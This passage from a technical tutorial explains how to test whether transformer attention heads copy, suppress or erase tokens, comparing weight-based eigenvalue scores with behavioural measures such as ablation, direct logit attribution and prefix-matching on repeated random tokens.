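We have to read u_k and v_k together because reversing the signs of both leaves the decomposition unchanged, so u_k alone cannot show whether a head raises or lowers a group of tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* criticises an earlier study's interpretation of singular vectors for not considering how inputs map to outputs. For copying, the useful quantity is u_k · v_k, which is positive if the head tends to raise the tokens it reads and negative if it tends to lower them.

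Singular vectors are also poorly defined when several singular values are nearly equal. In the seven-day shift, all seven singular values are 1. We can choose the individual days as the v_k and recover pairs such as " Monday" and " Tuesday", but any other set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 is equally valid and may mix all the days.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyse heads in terms of "modes", which are singular components of changes in a head's keys and values rather than of its weights. They add a vector representing a concept to a model's residual stream at one of ten positions, then ask the model which position they changed. For the OV circuit, they decompose W_O(ΔV)ᵀ, where ΔV is the change in the head's value vectors between runs with and without the added vector. This matrix has a row for each entry of the residual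 stream and a column for each position in the prompt, so in general it isn't square and has no eigenvalues.

Zou and colleagues use the modes to separate the size of a change from how well a head attends to it. For the five leading OV modes, concepts that the models located accurately produced changes 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as concepts that they located poorly, and the alignment between the modes and the head's attention weights was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong. This alignment measures whether a head attends to the positions where the values changed. It doesn't measure how the head's output relates to its input, so the result is not evidence of copying or suppression.

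### Scoring heads for named relations

If we know which mapping we want to find, we can test M for it directly. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* does this by applying the top-k test to lists of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's relation score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k outputs that the first token raises most. The suppression score instead uses the k outputs that the first token lowers most.

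The paper tested 20 relations and counted a head as implementing one if its score was at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation or its suppressive version, 20% to 36%, depending on the model, implemented at least one suppressive version. The share of heads that combined relations from different categories, such as knowledge and translation, ranged from 38% in GPT-2 XL to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. For such heads, a single eigenvalue score averages over several distinct operations.

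The relation scores also correlate with what heads do when the model runs, but more strongly for some relations than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's relation score and its output on short prompts was 0.95 for copying names, 0.76 for copying in general and 0.89 for mapping nouns to pronouns, but only 0.44 for mapping works to locations. In these measurements, the head could attend only to the word in question. When it could also attend to the rest of the prompt, the correlation for mapping a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

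The method's main limitation is that someone has to list the relations in advance, and both sides of each pair must be single tokens. To search more widely, the paper used the length ratio to select the 30 tokens on which each head acts most, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the outputs the head raises for those tokens. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, and its judgement of whether a pattern existed matched human judgement in 80% of the cases compared. It found fewer patterns in the early layers, where heads may work with features that do not correspond to output tokens. The eigenvalue score of M can miss such features too, because it also describes a head only by its effect on tokens.

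## Checking a verdict by running the model

M describes a head under three assumptions: the head attends to only one token, it reads only that token's embedding or effective embedding, and its output goes only to the unembedding. Any of these can fail on real text, and then a head with a score near 1 may copy nothing. To check whether it copies, we run the model and measure what the head does. Two of the measurements have almost the same name as the eigenvalue score, so we distinguish all three first.

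### Three scores with nearly the same name

Wang and colleagues' "copy score" is the top-five test on names from the section on suppression heads. They took 1,000 samples and applied the final layer normalisation before ranking the logits. The input comes from real prompts, but the score is computed as if the head attended fully to the name, and it leaves out everything that happens between the first layer and the head. They describe the negative name movers as having a "large *negative* copy score", meaning a high percentage computed from −W_OV, not a number below zero.

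Olsson and colleagues compute a "copying score" from the head's actual output:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Project the head's output onto the unembedding and subtract the mean logit change.
3. Set all negative changes to zero.
4. Divide the increase in the attended token's logit by the increase for all tokens in the sample.
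5. Rescale this ratio, which they say lies between 0 and 0.5, to run from −1 to 1. Average over ten sequences.

Because step 3 discards decreases, a score of −1 means that the head raises only tokens other than the attended one. Suppression heads and successor heads therefore both score −1. A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would also score close to −1, because the attended token would get only a small share of the total, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate a neutral head. To test for suppression, we can reverse the sign of the head's output before step 2 and check whether the score becomes high.

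| | Eigenvalue score | Copy score (Wang and colleagues) | Copying score (Olsson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from | Weights | Weights and early residual stream | Head's output on random tokens |
| Range | −1 to 1 | 0% to 100% | −1 to 1 |
| Head with random weights | About 0 | About 0.01% | Close to −1 |
| Suppression head | Negative | Close to 0%, high after reversing W_OV | −1 |

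In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues plotted their copying score against the eigenvalue score and reported that the two correlate well. M leaves out the least in these models. For larger models, they defined induction heads by behaviour, because analysing weights and eigenvalues becomes much more complicated once a model has MLPs. The two scores may therefore disagree for a late head in GPT-2 Small.

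### Prefix matching on repeated random tokens

The behavioural counterpart of the QK score is the attention that a head pays to the right positions in a repeated random sequence. Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tokens and repeated them once:

```
tokens = block + block            # 100 random tokens, twice
for i in the second copy:
    induction += A[i, i - 99]     # the token after the earlier copy
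    duplicate += A[i, i - 100]    # the earlier copy itself
divide both by 100
```

L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores in GPT-2 Small. They were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token, so they meet both conditions for an induction head. L4H11 and L2H2 were the heads that attended most to the previous token.

Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and put a start token in front. They say to average the attention to tokens that "preceded" the earlier copies of the current token. By their own definition of an induction head, these should be the tokens that followed those copies, as in the code above.

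Scores from the two procedures are not comparable. In the fourth copy, each token has three equally good targets, and a head has to divide its attention among them. If we average over all the individual attention entries, as instructed, a perfect head scores 1 with two copies but 0.5 with four. With four copies, each token position in the block has six entries that share a total attention of 3.

Olsson and colleagues also compared their prefix-matching score with the eigenvalues of the K-composition term in small attention-only models and found a good correlation.

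### Direct logit attribution

To see which logits a head changes on a particular text, we run the model, take the head's output at one position and project it onto the unembedding. This is direct logit attribution. It becomes more useful for checking M if we split the output by source position. Let e_j be the vector that M uses for the token at position j, and r_j the rest of the residual stream there. With the weights prepared as before, and leaving out constant offsets, position j contributes

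A_ij u_k · W_OV (e_j + r_j) / (σ_j σ_i)

to the logit of token k at position i. Here u_k is the token's row of W_U, σ_j is the standard deviation that the head's layer normalisation divides by, and σ_i is the one for the final normalisation.

The product u_k · W_OV e_j is an entry of M. The formula therefore shows that the prediction from M can fail on a text if the attention weight A_ij is close to zero or if the r_j term outweighs the e_j term. For example, if a token's diagonal entry in M is 3 and the r_j term is −4, the head lowers that token's logit instead of raising it.

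The prediction fits the name movers well. They attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. Across 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between a name mover's attention to a name and the projection of its output onto that name's unembedding vector. They left out the final normalisation's scaling, but say that approximating it gave similar results.

Unlike the centred eigenvalue score, direct logit attribution also includes any constant vector that the head adds whatever it attends to.

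### Ablation

Ablation measures a head's total effect on the model's predictions, whether or not that effect comes from copying. To check a claim about copying or suppression, we should therefore record the attended token's logit as well as the loss. Removing a copying head should lower this logit, and removing a suppression head should raise it.

The result depends on what replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues found that setting it to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead replaced it with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence template. This removes the information about which name the head moved but keeps the grammatical information the sentences share.

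Olsson and colleagues distinguish two versions of zero ablation:

- A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and recomputes everything after it.
- A pattern-preserving ablation first records all attention patterns in a normal run. It then sets the head's output to zero in a second run while forcing every head to keep its recorded pattern.

In the second version, removing the head can change what later heads move but not where they attend. The difference between the two results shows how much of the head's effect depends on changing where later heads attend.

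An ablation also needs a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares ablating a group of heads with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers, and with ablating every head in those layers. In a small model that had to recall a code word from earlier in a text, removing four first-layer heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer left accuracy unchanged. Without this control, we couldn't tell whether removing any four heads in that layer would have had the same effect.

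The same study reports that small groups of three to six induction heads are necessary in every model tested. The evidence is weaker for some models, such as OLMo 1B, which has a baseline accuracy of only 1% on the random sequences used for the test. If that accuracy was measured on all 2,000 sequences, the ablation could remove at most about 20 correct answers.

A head can matter even when removing it has little effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because of the self-repair described earlier. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes another kind of redundancy. In Llama-2-7B, token induction heads copy literal tokens, and concept induction heads copy the meanings of words. Removing the token induction heads destroys the model's ability to copy nonsense, but removing either group has little effect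 on copying English words, because the model can use the other group. A test that uses only ordinary words would therefore miss the role of both groups.

### Heads that rarely attend to the tokens in question

A copying head writes little if it attends elsewhere, and in many models most attention goes to the first token. Xu measures a head's preference for a type of target by dividing its attention to those positions by the share they would get if attention were spread evenly over the context. In a context of 256 tokens with one target, an even share is about 0.4%, so a ratio of 30 corresponds to about 12% of the head's attention. With a ratio of 30 as the threshold, at least 70% of the heads in Pythia 410M and in three larger models had the first token as their strongest target.

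Such a head can still have a second function. If we label each head only by its strongest target, we miss induction heads that attend to the first token whenever they find no match. Xu therefore screens all heads for the behaviour in question. In Pythia 410M, removing every head with an induction ratio of at least 50 reduced performance on the induction test to zero.

The choice of text also affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that L0H10 attends from a repeated name to its first mention. When tested on random tokens, it doesn't appear among the duplicate-token heads. On web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. A low score on random tokens therefore doesn't rule out a behaviour that depends on names or grammar.

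We can also weight the eigenvalue score by attention. To do this, we take the frequency-weighted version from the previous section and replace each token's share of the text with its share of the head's total attention, measured on a text sample. We should leave out the first position and report it separately, since a head may attend to it regardless of which token is there. The sum of the eigenvalues then reflects the tokens the head attends to. If the weighted score has a different sign from the original one, the original verdict depends on tokens that receive little of the head's attention.

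### Inputs from earlier layers

The split into e_j and r_j shows how much the output of earlier layers matters on one text. To summarise this effect over many texts, we can average the residual stream at the head's layer over all occurrences of each token and use the averages as the columns of E. If the score changes sign when we use these averages, it depends on information that M normally omits. Rare tokens need many texts before their averages are reliable, so it is best to compute the original and averaged scores on the same subset of common tokens.

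Averaging removes whatever differs between occurrences, and this can be the information the head moves. In the name task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small attend from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads. Their output carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention, which earlier heads had written at the second mention.

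To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences. The logit difference between the correct and the repeated name was approximately

2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and t is the same for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. M describes only what these heads do with token identity, which is the smaller part of their function here.

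### Outputs that later heads read

The S-inhibition heads also violate the third assumption, that only the unembedding reads a head's output. Their output enters the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to the repeated name. Ablating the S-inhibition heads would make the model more likely to predict that name, so they look like suppression heads. But they suppress the name by redirecting other heads, so the score of an S-inhibition head's own M could be positive or negative.

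A full ablation would show this effect, but a pattern-preserving ablation would hide most of it because it keeps the name movers' attention fixed. Another check is to measure how a change in the head's output affects the logits directly, without passing through other heads, as in the section on suppression heads. If this direct effect is small and the full effect is large, the eigenvalue score is the wrong evidence for the head's role.

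The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 play different roles on different inputs. On repeated random tokens, they copy. In the name task, they attend from the second mention of the repeated name to the token after its first mention, and the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate that first mention. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the output of these two heads and the duplicate-token heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they changed the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that fall. The labels "induction head" and "copying head" accurately describe what L5H5 does on random tokens, but they don't explain its contribution to the name task.

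### Heads that erase earlier output

Elhage and colleagues only suspected that some heads with negative eigenvalues delete earlier output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in a language model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 entries. They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a with the projection ratio

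PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

If b is an early head's output and a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along its direction. On 300 text samples, the ratio for L0H2 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to about 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output and together removed a median of about 91% of it.

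To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' value input. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. A head that wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output for some other reason would have continued to do so.

#### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution credits L0H2 with output that later heads erase. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's two most likely next tokens and found a correlation of −0.70 between L0H2's apparent contribution and that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

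They also constructed prompts on which the attribution is wrong. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts " bottom", and L0H2 appears to raise " bottom" relative to " top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, this apparent contribution barely changed, so it cannot reflect the content of the prompt. The same replacement had a large effect for the heads with the largest apparent contributions on these prompts.

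An erasing head can be mistaken for a suppression head in the same way. If it removes the part of L0H2's output that points towards " bottom", attribution shows it lowering the logit of " bottom", even in texts where the word never occurs. A suppression head acts only on words in the context, so replacing the word should remove the effect. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, since averaging can cancel accidental effects. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input and measures the result. They studied one head in one model, so it is still unclear how common erasure is.

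They did not compute eigenvalues for the erasing heads, but erasure can be checked directly from the weights. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions the early head writes to. If a later head erases whatever is written there, the small matrix Qᵀ W_OV Q should have mostly negative eigenvalues. M may not show this pattern, because the early head's output need not lie in the directions that token embeddings occupy.

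#### Negative diagonals in vision transformers

*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) reports a related pattern in pretrained vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. The product of the value and output weights tends to have a clearly negative diagonal, and the product of the query and key weights often has a positive one. Together, these weights would tend to make each patch attend to similar patches and subtract their content from its own representation.

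This product is the sum of W_OV over all the heads in a layer, so its trace can be negative even if a single head's trace is positive. The models have no token unembedding, so the result can't show whether heads suppress predictions. Erasure is a possible interpretation, but Trockman and Kolter did not test for it.

They tested whether the sign matters for training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a vision transformer that started with negative diagonals reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 89.7% with positive ones. This shows that a negative diagonal is a good starting point, but it doesn't show what a trained head does with it. In language models they found a less clear pattern, often with both signs reversed. A positive value-output diagonal fits McDougall and colleagues' observation that most heads in language models copy.

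### Copying shared between heads

So far we have treated each head as a separate unit. Two heads that attend to the same positions act on the logits through the sum of their matrices, and the sum can copy tokens that neither head copies alone. For example, suppose one head copies the gender of a pronoun and another copies whether it is a subject or an object. If both attend to " he", the logits change as follows:

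| | Gender head | Subject/object head | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in " he" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in " him" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in " she" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in " her" | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The same holds for the other three pronouns. Each head alone raises the logits of the attended pronoun and one other pronoun equally, so no token passes the top-k test with k = 1, but the two heads together raise the attended pronoun's logit most. The eigenvalue score is 1 for each head and for the pair, so it doesn't distinguish a single head from the pair.

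To score a pair of heads, we stack their weights and use the earlier code without further changes:

```
V = V_1 stacked on top of V_2         # 128 x 768
O = W_O1 placed next to W_O2          # 768 x 128
S = V @ K @ O                         # 128 x 128
```

The trace of the pair is the sum of the two traces, but we have to recompute the eigenvalues and the top-k share. The sum is meaningful only if the heads attend to the same positions with similar weights, which we can check on repeated random tokens. We should also choose the heads by their attention before looking at their scores, and compare the result with random pairs. Otherwise, we might search through many combinations and find one that copies well by chance.

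*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* more generally questions whether the head is the right unit of analysis. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any input. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads. Most heads in one layer contribute to previous-token behaviour. The paper finds that this behaviour uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit, which suggests that these carry different information about the previous token.

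This affects the K-composition term, which contains the OV circuit of a single previous-token head. If several heads share the work, an induction head may match tokens using the sum of what they write, and the term for any one of them may give only a weak score. We can replace W_OV(prev) with

Σ_h a_h W_OV^h

where a_h is head h's average attention to the previous position. The sum should include the weak heads as well as the ones with clear attention patterns.

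### Matching the score with the behaviour

In the table, "direct effect" means the result of direct logit attribution on text, and the score is that of M for one head.

| Eigenvalue score | Behaviour | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The head raises the tokens it attends to | Copying | Compare each token with others of its kind, to separate words from grammar |
| High | The head attends mostly to the first token | Its usual targets are missing from the text | Repeated random tokens, then text with names and repeated phrases |
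| High | The head attends to ordinary tokens but doesn't raise them | Information from earlier layers outweighs the embedding | Split the input into e_j and r_j |
| High | Small direct effect, large effect when ablated | Later heads read the output | Compare full and pattern-preserving ablation |
| High | Large direct effect, small effect when ablated | Other heads do the same job, or later heads erase the output | Ablate the heads as a group; track the projection ratio |
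| Near zero | The head raises the tokens it attends to | It copies only some tokens, or copies with information from earlier layers | Average the diagonal by token group; use average inputs from text |
| Near zero | The head raises related tokens | A relation such as succession | Top-k test on pairs of related tokens |
| Positive | Several heads attend to the same place and none passes the top-k test | Shared copying | Score the stacked heads |
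| Negative | The head lowers the tokens it attends to | Suppression | Check whether earlier layers already predict those tokens |
| Negative | The head lowers tokens that are absent from the text | Erasure | Remove the earlier head's output from the value input |
| Negative | The head raises the tokens it attends to | Those tokens are exceptions, or earlier layers reverse the effect | Read their diagonal entries, then split the input |
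| Any | Ablation raises a token's logit, but the direct effect on it is small | The head steers later heads away from the token | Replace the head's output only in the later heads' queries |
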